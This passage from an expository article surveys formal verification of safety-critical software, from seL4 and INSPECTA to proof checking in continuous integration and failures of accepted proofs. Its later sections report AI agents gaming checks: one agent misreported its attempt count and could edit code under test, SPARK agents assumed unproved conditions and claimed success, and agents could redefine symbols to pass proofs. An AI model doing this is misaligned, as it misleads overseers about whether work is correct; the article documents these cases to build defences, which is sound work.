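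Timing is a larger gap. The limiter might send the right command too late, and the proof shows that every kernel call finishes but not how soon. Researchers once calculated an upper bound on the kernel's running time for an older Arm processor. Since then the kernel has changed, the analysis tool is no longer maintained, and Arm stopped publishing the necessary instruction timings for a while. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues write in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) that seL4 consequently "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

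Sillitoe and colleagues have rebuilt the timing analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, but so far it uses placeholder values, such as ten passes for every loop. With these values, the estimate for the slowest kernel call is about 21 million processor cycles, or 21 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second. They regard this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate and expect proved instruction timings in early 2027. A newer variant of seL4, which gives each program a budget of processor time, now has a proof of its C code on RISC-V. The proof shows that the code handles budgets as specified, but it doesn't bound how long the kernel itself takes.

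Programs can also leak information through timing, for instance when one program's use of a cache slows down another. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover these timing channels. Sison (2026) describes work on proving protection against them and notes that some processors lack the instructions needed to close them all.

### From a model to a binary

INSPECTA, a project led by the aerospace company Collins and funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to connect contracts like the drone's to running software. Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, draws it as a chain of proofs. If engineers built the drone's limiter this way, it would pass through these links:

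1. The architecture model. Engineers describe the components and their connections in a modelling language, SysML v2 or AADL. They assume that the model matches the physical drone.
2. The contracts. Engineers write these by hand, using AGREE for the architecture and a language called GUMBO for individual tasks. AGREE proves that the contracts fit together, but whether they express what the drone needs is a matter of judgement.
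3. The infrastructure code. A tool called HAMR generates the code that starts each task and carries messages between tasks. It also generates the file that tells seL4 which memory each component may write to, so an arrow in the model becomes a capability in the running system.
4. The Verus contracts. HAMR translates each GUMBO contract into preconditions and postconditions for Verus and puts them on an empty Rust function. These are generated, and the translation has to be right.
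5. The Rust code. A developer fills in the function, and Verus proves that it meets the translated contract. HAMR also generates tests that feed the component random inputs and check the outputs against an executable version of the contract.
6. The kernel. seL4's isolation is proved, within the limits described above.
7. The binary. Hardin's diagram has a "(Verified) Compiler" here, with the first word in brackets. The machine code of the kernel has a proof on some processors. The standard Rust compiler has none, so engineers have to assume that it translates the components correctly. The tests from link 5 give some evidence, because they run compiled code.

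The infrastructure code is hard to classify. Cofer and colleagues describe an earlier version of the tools, in which an SMT solver proved that the generated configuration contained every information flow in the model and no others. For the drone, this would establish that only the limiter is connected to the controller, but it wouldn't show that the generated code delivers each message correctly. In *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action*, Hatcliff, Robby and Belt (2025) present a formal description in Isabelle, more than 140 pages long, of how the generated systems should behave. They connected it to the code generator "by manual inspection".

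Hatcliff and colleagues applied the whole process to an infant incubator, a public example from a US aviation handbook on requirements. The example has six real-time tasks and about 36 requirements for individual components. One task compares the current temperature with the desired range and switches the heater on or off. Verus reports an error while the function for this task is empty and accepts it once the developer adds the right code.

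One proof assistant checked the xv6 proof from end to end, but INSPECTA combines results from several tools with different logics, so a mistake in translating between them can go unnoticed. For example, if a contract uses real numbers in AGREE and floating-point numbers in Rust, the two tools prove different statements, and only the Rust version includes values such as NaN. Hardin claims that engineers can generate "comprehensive formal assurance across the entire development stack". In his July abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Cofer more cautiously describes the evidence as still being developed, which better fits the current state of the chain.

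### Combining proofs with tests and assumptions

The contracts in this chain are either proved or not, which is little help with a neural network that is usually right. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that it holds, along with a confidence c. A confidence of 99.9% means that the method produces a correct bound at least 999 times out of 1,000. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

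- A proof in Lean gives p = 1.
- Tests give a statistical bound. The tool runs n random simulations, counts how many satisfy the contract, and calculates p for the chosen confidence.
- For an assumption, the engineer simply states p and c, based for instance on a manufacturer's specification.

If two components have bounds p₁ and p₂, the bound for the system is

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ × c₂.

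The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related. Multiplying the confidences, however, requires independent evidence for each component. The bound weakens quickly as parts are added. With 99% confidence in each part, it gives at least 90% confidence that ten parts all work, but for a hundred parts that minimum falls to 0%.

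Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated emergency brake that has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, which stands in for a learned component, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's makers guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser has the same guarantee in clear weather, and the camera has none. If two of the three readings are within 10 centimetres of the true distance, the median must be too, because it cannot lie outside the range between those two. The camera, like the drone's planner, can then output anything, and the median will still be within 10 centimetres of the true distance.

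Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations. A Lean proof covered these, and the tool tested the rest for eight hours. Another Lean proof showed that the software commands full braking when the measured distance is too short. The team assumed that the brakes themselves respond as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The bound for the perception system was 95.59%, so the result for the car was 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. When the team tested the perception system as a whole for the same time, the result was 91.55%.

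The published logs suggest that most of this improvement came from a lower estimated failure rate, although Vin and colleagues attribute it to a better use of testing time. When they tested perception as a whole, it violated its contract in 220 of 3,594 valid simulations, or 6.1%. In the split analysis, it did so in 5.4% of the tested situations, and the tool counted the untested third as free of errors, which gives 3.6% overall. The 6.1% and 3.6% figures estimate the same failure rate, and the difference is too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees in the conditions where the split analysis ran no simulations, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. In either case, about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained come from the lower failure rate and only about half a point from a more precise estimate.

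The study also contained no neural network. Its simulated camera reported the true distance plus a little random noise, whereas a real network might misjudge the distance to every white lorry in low sun. The bound applies to the simulator and its mix of weather and traffic, in which neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h). Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

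The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate of its movement. This estimate is again simulated by adding errors to the true position. The sensors and motors are assumed to meet their guarantees when satellite reception is good and the wind is moderate, and these conditions held in 53% of the situations. Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, while those for the car had taken people a long time. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements itself, so Claude Code could not weaken them.

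None of the simulated flights failed. In that case, the formula for the bound is simple:

p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

Testing the whole drone for eight hours produced 1,752 flights and a lower bound of 99.61% on its success rate, at 99.9% confidence. The split analysis simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as successful because the proof covered them, which raised the bound to 99.81%.

A bound of 99.81% still allows about one flight in 500 to come too close to the wall. It also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs, so it may no longer hold if the drone moves to a windier site. The limiter's proof covers every command, however rare. To lower the bound on failures to one in a million flights by testing alone, the team would need about 6.9 million flights without a failure, which would take more than three and a half years at the speed of their simulations.

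## How does proof fit into an ordinary development pipeline?

The proofs in a chain like INSPECTA's apply to one version of a system, but a team may change its software several times a day. Most teams use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests the software whenever an engineer commits a change to the shared code. If the software has proofs, the server has to check those too. The engineer who made the change probably has no training in formal proof but still has to understand the result and act on it.

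### What happens after a commit

Suppose an engineer wants the drone to be able to back away from obstacles. The engineer changes the limiter so that negative commands down to −50 centimetres per second pass through instead of becoming 0, and commits the change. A complete pipeline would take these steps:

1. Find the affected proofs. The limiter's code has changed, so its verification conditions need checking. Its contract is still the same, so proofs that rely only on the contract are not affected yet.
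2. Reuse old results. The server stores every result with a fingerprint of everything the proof depended on, such as the code, the contracts, the lemmas and the version of the solver. If the fingerprint hasn't changed, the old result still holds. If the fingerprint left out a contract that the proof relies on, the server could report a proof that no longer works.
3. Run the checker on the rest. It can no longer prove that r is at least 0.
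4. Attempt a repair. The repair tool may change invariants and lemmas, but not the code or the contract. Here it must fail, because the postcondition is false.
5. Return a counterexample. With max at 200 and a command of −30, the limiter returns −30. (A pipeline could look for a counterexample before attempting a repair, since finding one makes the repair pointless.)
6. Ask a person whether the contract should change. The engineer proposes −50 ≤ r ≤ max, and the limiter meets this new contract. But now the contracts don't fit together, because the flight controller assumes a speed between 0 and 2,000. Whoever is responsible for the controller has to decide whether the drone may fly backwards.

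A change that only tidies up the limiter's code would usually pass at step 3 within seconds. Large proofs take longer to check, and rebuilding the xv6 proof takes more than an hour, so a team would probably check only the affected parts after each commit and run the full check overnight.

At Collins, GitHub's automation service runs the verification tool AGREE on architecture models when an engineer checks them in, and emails the engineer if verification fails (Cofer, 2024, *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*). The engineer then has to interpret AGREE's counterexample and repair the model. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this sometimes took days or weeks. The assistant it describes, AGREE-Dog, uses a language model to explain the counterexample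 in English and suggest repairs. If the engineer accepts one, the assistant applies it, runs AGREE on the whole model again and sends the result to the shared repository.

The team tested AGREE-Dog on 13 versions of a car model of about 400 lines, after planting faults in the steering, the transmission and the top-level control. They report that every model eventually passed AGREE and that repairs took minutes or less, but they give no timed comparison with manual repair. They also warn that some suggested repairs violate the system's requirements. Such a repair might change the drone controller's contract to accept speeds down to −50. The model would then pass AGREE even if the controller's code couldn't handle a negative speed.

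### A year of changes at Amazon

The best-known industrial figures are for s2n, Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), automation updated the proofs after 953 of 956 code changes in one year. Amazon needed proof engineers for the other three, or about once every four months.

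This evidence is second-hand, and DARPA doesn't say how long the checks took, how large the changes were or how many would have broken a proof without the automation. Cryptographic code also suits this kind of maintenance. DARPA mentions that Amazon used it to improve performance, and a faster encryption routine still has to compute the same mathematical function. The specification can stay fixed for years, whereas the drone's requirements might change with every new customer.

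Companies also choose which code to prove. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), an article about the methods of the formal verification company Galois, recommends applying proof to the parts of a system where it has the most impact. Tests and code audits cover the rest. Galois also reports that AutoSAW, its tool for repairing proofs automatically, worked on 94% of the proofs it was tried on, although an engineer still had to write the first proof.

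### The PROVERS programme

DARPA cited the Amazon result as grounds for confidence when it set up PROVERS, the programme that funds INSPECTA. As DARPA's *PROVERS* page explains, the programme grew out of PEARLS, an exploratory project on using machine learning to generate and maintain proofs. PROVERS lasts 42 months, in three phases, and aims to let ordinary software developers use formal methods without much disruption to their work. It has four kinds of participant:

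- Tool teams build the proof tools, fit them into development pipelines and collect data on how developers use them.
- Platform teams supply the systems to verify and request changes to them, so that the tool teams have to maintain their proofs.
- A red team attacks the systems, with two to four weeks for each assessment.
- A separate federally funded research centre evaluates the results.

The evaluation includes the percentage of proof lines that people have to change by hand after an update, and the number of classes of property that the tools can prove. DARPA also suggested measuring "friction", the effort it takes a programmer to adopt a tool and keep using it. Experts may do as much of the work as they like in the first phase, but in the third, developers without training in formal methods have to demonstrate the tools themselves.

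That last requirement is a good test of whether the tools are usable. The test of maintenance is weaker, because tool teams can prepare for the changes, which an engineer maintaining a product often can't do. DARPA planned eight rounds of change requests (two in the first phase, four in the second and two in the third) and told applicants that these were not meant to be surprises. The red team looks for security weaknesses but doesn't check whether the requirements are right.

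### Mission software on seL4

INSPECTA has two platforms, one open and one restricted. The open platform is a drone system that the engineering company DornerWorks maintains and other researchers can study. The restricted platform is RapidEdge, Collins's mission software for small uncrewed aircraft. An operator gives RapidEdge a goal, and it coordinates several aircraft by sending guidance commands, such as an airspeed or a bank angle, to each autopilot. Its role is much like the planner's in the example drone.

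*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a first trial in which the team ran RapidEdge, unmodified, in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. The virtual machine ran on a real development board connected to a simulation of the aircraft and its payload. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft, and its flight behaviour matched that in an earlier flight demonstration.

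Nobody verified RapidEdge itself. The proof in this trial was seL4's, and Cofer writes that it guarantees isolation and control over everything that enters and leaves the virtual machine. That claim was somewhat premature in September 2025, because the security proofs for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, which this board uses, were finished only in 2026. The trial also didn't yet include the firewall and behaviour monitor that are supposed to check RapidEdge's messages and actions. The next steps included adding both and using INSPECTA's own tools to analyse and build the system. So far, the team had shown that existing mission software can run on seL4, which is necessary before verified components can protect the rest of the aircraft from that software.

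RapidEdge needs several cores to run fast enough, but seL4's support for this was still under development. The engineers ran one virtual machine on the board. Two RapidEdge applications didn't fit on its single core and stayed in the simulator. The flight hardware was also about to change, so the engineers used a development board with the same family of chips and planned to move to the new hardware later. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), John Hatcliff writes that his team's HAMR tools are now being applied to RapidEdge, but he gives no results.

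### From English requirements to contracts

In the INSPECTA chain, engineers write the contracts by hand. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this step for the infant incubator they call the Isolette, which comes from the US aviation handbook. The incubator's requirements take up 37 pages of a 147-page document and include tables and figures as well as English text.

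Tahat and colleagues first gave the requirements to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without special guidance. After 33 minutes it had not completed any block of contracts in GUMBO, INSPECTA's contract language. They think its training data contained too little GUMBO. Codex also tended towards AADL, an older modelling language, although the task used SysML v2.

The team then wrote what they call meta-rules, reusable instructions for turning one kind of English sentence into a contract. One rule turns sentences of the form "If X, then Y shall be Z" into a contract that assumes X and guarantees that Y equals Z. For the incubator, X might be "the mode is normal and the temperature is below the desired range", Y might be the heater control, and Z might be "on". Another rule covers sentences such as "the heater setting shall not be changed". A contract can't express this using only the current inputs,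 so the rule adds a variable that stores the previous setting.

To make a rule, the team starts with a requirement that already has a verified contract, extracts a candidate rule from the pair, and tests it on a small sample of other requirements. They keep the rule if the tools accept enough of the resulting contracts within a fixed budget. Otherwise, they refine it with an expert's help.

With the rules in place, Codex works in a loop:

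1. It writes the contracts, and HAMR generates the surrounding code.
2. HAMR and a verifier called Logika check the contracts, the connections between components and the application code.
3. If a check fails, the error goes back to Codex, which revises its work and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

In the recorded demonstration, these checks found assumptions that didn't match across a connection between components, a fault that is easy to miss when reading one contract at a time. The slides give these figures for the two approaches:

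| | Codex alone | Codex with meta-rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Input tokens | 19 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | 85,000 | 51,800 |
| Reasoning tokens | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| Result | no contract block finished | more than 40 contracts, all checks passed |

In a second experiment, the agent worked on the application code, which is written in Slang, a subset of the programming language Scala. It adapted the tests, repaired about 17 type errors and continued until the code compiled and passed Logika. This took less than 20 minutes and used about 3.3 million tokens, about 3 million of them from a cache. People only had to give high-level approval.

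The abstract for the talk *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* describes the application logic as predefined, so the agent wrote the contracts and fixed the code but didn't design the incubator's control software from the requirements. The abstract also reports a 58-fold increase in task throughput. The slides seem to show rates of 0.06 and 1.67, which would be a 28-fold increase. Neither ratio means much, because the first run finished nothing.

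A newer model may account for part of the improvement, because the labels on the team's videos name GPT-5.1 for the failed run and GPT-5.2 for the successful one. The 25 minutes also exclude the experts' work on the rules. The incubator was a favourable choice too. As Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR*, its models, contracts and verified code were already public, and Tahat and colleagues developed their rules on the same example. A fairer test would use requirements for a system that was absent from the model's training data and new to the rule-writers.

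The experiment is one small case, reported by the people who built the tool. They don't report how many of the new contracts an independent engineer judged faithful to the English. The verified code was in Slang. Support for Rust programs running on seL4, which INSPECTA ultimately needs, was still to come, as was a trial on a DornerWorks system. I think the experiment is good evidence that a general model needs guidance in a rare contract language, but weaker evidence about how much engineering time the method saves.

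### Starting with tests

INSPECTA starts from a model of the whole system, whereas VERSE, Galois's project under PROVERS, starts from C code that a team already has. Galois's *VERSE* page criticises older methods because a specification gave developers no benefit without a finished proof. In VERSE, developers write specifications next to their code in a language called CN. They can test the code against a specification straight away, with the option of proving it later.

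Suppose the drone's software has a C function that adds 1 to a count of rejected commands stored at address p. A developer could specify the function in stages.

- The first specification states only that the function may read and write the whole number at p, and hands back that permission when it finishes. CN can generate memory contents, run the function and report if it touches anything else.
- The next version adds that the new count is the old count plus 1, and the same kind of test checks this too.
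- The developer then asks for a proof, which fails. If the count is already the largest number that a C integer can hold, adding 1 overflows, and the C language doesn't define what happens next. A hundred random tests would probably miss that one value. The developer has to rule it out in the precondition or change the code.

The tests are possible because CN uses a restricted form of separation logic, the logic of memory ownership behind the xv6 proof. Ordinary separation logic is hard to evaluate while a program runs, because a tool may have to consider many ways to divide up memory. *Fulminate* (2025) showed that CN's restricted form can be turned into practical runtime checks. Economou, Memarian and colleagues (2026) used the same specifications for runtime checks, random tests and machine-checked proof on a component of a production hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.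 The Iris Project's *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove* slides put proof last in the workflow and label it "if desired".

Language models can help with the first stage. In *CNnotator*, Byrnes and Dodds (2026) had models write CN specifications of how C functions use memory. CN then ran 100 generated tests on each function, and the model could revise a failed specification up to six times. The best model, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 30 of 31 functions, 28 of them at the first attempt. Most of the functions were under 50 lines long, and CN tested the specifications but did not prove them. Byrnes and Dodds inspected o3's results by hand and found no errors, but they warn that a model can pass the tests with a specification that requires too much, such as permission to use an array twice as long as the function needs.

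They also built a version around Claude Code in less than a day, instead of several weeks. It performed about as well in limited trials, but it could edit the function under test, and it once reported three attempts when the logs showed eight. An unattended pipeline would therefore need a separate check on the agent's changes, like CAPRI's.

A team that adopts proof gradually gets some benefit early, but it has to keep track of which contracts it has proved and which it has only tested. The argument that the drone's motors stay within their rated power depends on the limiter's contract holding for every command. If the team has only tested that contract on a hundred commands, it has some evidence that the motors stay within their rated power, but not a proof.

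VERSE's tools have also produced proofs. In another abstract for the seL4 Summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois describes using CN to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. A tight schedule and budget ruled out rewriting the driver in a newer language designed for verification. The team verified the driver together with a model of the device reconstructed from its datasheet. They replaced seL4's system calls with minimally specified stand-ins, so the proof depends on these stand-ins as well as on the datasheet.

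### Can ordinary developers use these tools?

*Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software*, Burns's article from Carnegie Mellon University about the Verus team's part in PROVERS, announces that researchers have made it possible for non-experts to prove their code correct. But Bryan Parno, one of the researchers, describes this in the article as the goal of the work. The article doesn't report a trial with non-experts.

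DornerWorks used INSPECTA's tools to build and verify a firewall for the open drone platform. Hatcliff and colleagues say the company found a tenfold reduction in development time, but they don't say what the company was comparing. DornerWorks also builds seL4 systems commercially, so its engineers are not typical developers.

The US defence department is still collecting evidence on formal methods. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, reports that a 2025 assessment of one product found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but he gives no figures. He attributes slow adoption partly to a shortage of experts, and says the department still has to work out how to fit formal methods into continuous integration. His office proposes that programmes start with simpler measures, such as automatically extracting a description of the architecture, and move on to proofs of correctness later. Pilot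 projects are due to collect more data until 2028.

As of October 2026, there seem to be no public figures for the most important measures in PROVERS: how many lines of proof people had to change by hand, what the red team found, and how well developers without training in formal methods managed on their own. The third phase is supposed to test how well such developers manage.

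## What can still be wrong once a proof is accepted?

Suppose the drone team's server reports that the limiter meets its contract. That result still depends on several things the proof doesn't establish. The checker may have a bug. The proof may use an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The specification may leave out something important, the compiler may translate the code wrongly, and the processor or the surroundings may not behave as the engineers assumed. Everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold is called its trusted base.

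### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is a famous open problem about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 3 gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean he had produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean listed no axioms for it. But the disproof was invalid, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows.

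Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in part in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in how the kernel checks definitions of data types. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To check a nested definition like this, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type. When a type had a parameter that none of its values used, the kernel left that parameter out of the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expression supplied for it.

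That expression could therefore be nonsense. In the version kept in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the expression reads a field of one record type from a value of an unrelated type, like asking for the altitude of a calendar date. Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because Lean's front end checks the expression before the kernel receives it. The false proof used a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean during the build, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

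De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean (2026) release notes date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to the same day, although Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release had the fix. Anyone with an important Lean proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel, which takes only computing time.

### What a second checker adds

nanoda did check the lost parameter, but it had a different bug. When an expression read a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix had appeared a week before Gopinathan's report, but the Collatz proof passed the older version. The proof put exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda accepted into the place where Lean's kernel didn't look. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

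Brossard concludes that rechecking with an independent program was not enough to protect against this flaw. De Moura argues that rechecking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs. His argument is strongest for honest mistakes, since a faulty proof that happens to trigger a bug in one checker is very unlikely to trigger a different bug in another. But a person or model searching for a way past both checkers can look for one bug in each and combine them.

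The second checker also has to be truly independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a later bug let version 4.33.0 of the official kernel, which already had the Collatz fix, accept another proof of False. The kernel derived a faulty induction rule for a data type, and derived the same rule again when it rechecked the exported proof. Kernels that independently construct the rule rejected the proof.

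More such bugs are likely to turn up. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the version 4.32.1 notes from Lean (2026). The August notes from Lean (2026) list several others. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

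### Checking a solver's answers

Verus accepts a function if the SMT solver Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, and it has no small kernel to check the proof. An "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to test unless the solver also writes a certificate that lists its reasoning, whereas a "satisfiable" result can come with values that anyone can test against the query.

Take four statements about x and y, each of which is either true or false:

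1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate that the four statements can't all be true needs two steps. Step 5 derives x from statements 1 and 2, because if x were false, statement 1 would make y true and statement 2 would make it false. Step 6 derives a contradiction from step 5 and statements 3 and 4, because when x is true, statement 3 makes y true and statement 4 makes it false. Each step names the statements it uses, so a checker doesn't have to search and can be small enough for someone to prove correct.

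In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to extend the Z3 solver so that it writes certificates, and to build proved checkers for those certificates. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages, which were the project's own examples and three of the checkers. The project also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3. The certificates don't cover all of Verus's translation from Rust to solver queries. Philipp validates only its last step and still trusts the front end.

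A verifier can also fail by stopping before it gives a complete result. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), Verus listed only some of the errors, then crashed before printing its final summary. The project's software safely treats any run without a summary as undecided.

### Proofs that assume what they should prove

A programmer can leave a gap in a proof by using a placeholder for a missing proof, such as "assume" in Verus or "sorry" in Lean, or by marking a Verus function as external. Verus accepts an external function's postcondition without checking its body. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives the example of an external function whose postcondition is "false". A proof that calls this function can establish any contract, and Verus reports no errors.

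Agents do use these gaps to pass a check. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK. When an agent couldn't prove some conditions for a key-exchange component, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this in the agent's instructions, but the agent then excluded code from proof in many places. He could not ban that too, because some code, such as network socket handling, has to stay outside the proof.

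Assumptions can also be legitimate. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software issues, uses axioms to summarise functions that a change doesn't touch. The cryptographic-library project had a good reason to let an agent weaken an internal contract, because the tool that generated the contract had made it too strong. An audit can list axioms and weakened contracts, but someone still has to judge whether they are justified.

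Lean has the most developed audits. Its manual ranks them by how much dishonesty they can withstand, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

| Audit | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The editor's check marks | the kernel accepted this theorem | gaps in theorems it relies on |
| Listing the axioms | finds "sorry" and added axioms in everything the theorem uses | theorems inserted without a kernel check |
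| lean4checker | replays the stored proofs through the kernel | doctored files, or a changed meaning for the statement |
| comparator | builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | kernel bugs, or a wrong statement in the trusted copy |

The Collatz proof could get past comparator because comparator normally uses only the official kernel. Lean's documentation for comparator describes an option to also run nanoda.

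These precautions are fairly new in everyday use. In a discussion with Rute, Yury Kudryashov said that Lean's mathematical library relied on warnings to catch unfinished proofs and on human reviewers to catch added axioms (Rute and Kudryashov, 2025). He thought this worked well as long as nobody was trying to fool the reviewers. That condition doesn't hold for an agent that gets credit only for a finished proof.

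Some tricks don't require adding an axiom. Ye and colleagues describe how an agent could redefine the symbol ≤. If the new definition makes "r ≤ max" always true, every limiter satisfies it. Their benchmark therefore restores all the protected definitions before it checks a submission. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) also forbids new imports in its proof tasks, because an imported file can hide a redefinition.

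### Correct proofs of useless specifications

None of these audits would object to this program, which is supposed to sort a list:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition means that the output is in ascending order. The program always returns an empty list, which has no two elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts it. Adding requirements helps, but it takes several attempts to exclude every useless answer:

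| What the specification requires | Useless output it allows for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | none |

A faulty precondition can be just as harmful. If the limiter required max to be both at least 0 and less than 0, Dafny would accept any code for it, because no call could meet the precondition. The mistake would become apparent only when someone tried to verify a program that calls the limiter.

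Philipp's SPARK software passed every proof but still had two faults. In one, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when computing keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. SSH computes each key from four fields in a fixed order: a shared secret, a hash of the exchange, a letter for the kind of key, and a session number. The agent swapped the hash and the letter. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the initial handshake worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed.

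The other fault was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Philipp presents FrodoKEM as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification, but his table lists only a proof that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows. The same is true of the SSH code. In both cases, the tool had no specification of the correct result.

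### Testing the specification

The simplest remedy is to test a specification on examples. Given the input 3, 1, 2, a good specification for sorting accepts 1, 2, 3 as the result and rejects the empty list. In the certificate project, Philipp had reviewing agents look for counterexamples to each specification, and these became test cases that the specification must reject. The agent that writes specifications for *SWE-Proof* checks whether a program could meet the specification and still fail one of the tests for the real software. But examples only cover cases that someone has thought of. The faulty FrodoKEM code, for instance, passed all the test data for the smallest version.

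Mutation testing changes the program slightly and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak. The limiter's contract is too weak in this way, because a program that always returns 0 also meets it. Philipp tried something similar on a proved certificate checker by swapping the calls that announce acceptance and rejection. The altered checker still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. He then extended the proof to cover the announcement.

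Mutation would also have revealed the gap in the SSH specification, since the proofs succeed with the two fields in either order, but it would not have shown which order is right. Sometimes the proofs still succeed because a change is harmless, and a person has to recognise these cases. For example, replacing "command > max" with "command ≥ max" in the limiter has no effect, since both versions return max when command equals max. Mutation also cannot reveal a case that both the program and the specification omit, such as a sensor that stops sending data.

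A two-way check, which compares an operation with its reverse, can pass even when both are wrong. lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, has a theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. Similarly, two copies of the faulty SSH program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. The test against OpenSSH revealed the fault because other people had written OpenSSH.

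Another check is to prove that the specification allows exactly one output for each input. This would expose the first three specifications for sorting, but not the mistake of writing "descending" instead of "ascending".

Only people can compare a specification with what they want, and they overlook things. The xv6 proof team missed a serious hole in their crash theorem, although an agent had written it down. In the certificate project, Philipp freezes each specification after review so that the agents implementing it can't weaken it. He acknowledges that a wrong specification can be frozen too.

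### Below the source code

A proof usually covers a program's source code, but the machine runs the compiler's output, and compilers have bugs. Some proofs themselves depend on the compiler. Lean, for example, can settle certain claims by running compiled code instead of having its kernel work through the calculation. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), requesting one character at an enormously distant position in a text returned an empty text under Lean's logical definition but the whole text in compiled code. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction, Fermat's Last Theorem.

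This was not a kernel bug, and listing the axioms shows that the proof relies on the compiler. A related trick is harder to spot. Ye and colleagues describe how an agent can prove facts about one version of a function and use an annotation to make Lean run a different version. Lean doesn't check that the two agree.

lean-zip provides a recent example of faults outside a proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April 2026 in which a Claude agent bombarded the program with malformed files. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size that a program requests. A crafted file of 156 bytes claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits,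 so the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for far more data than that.

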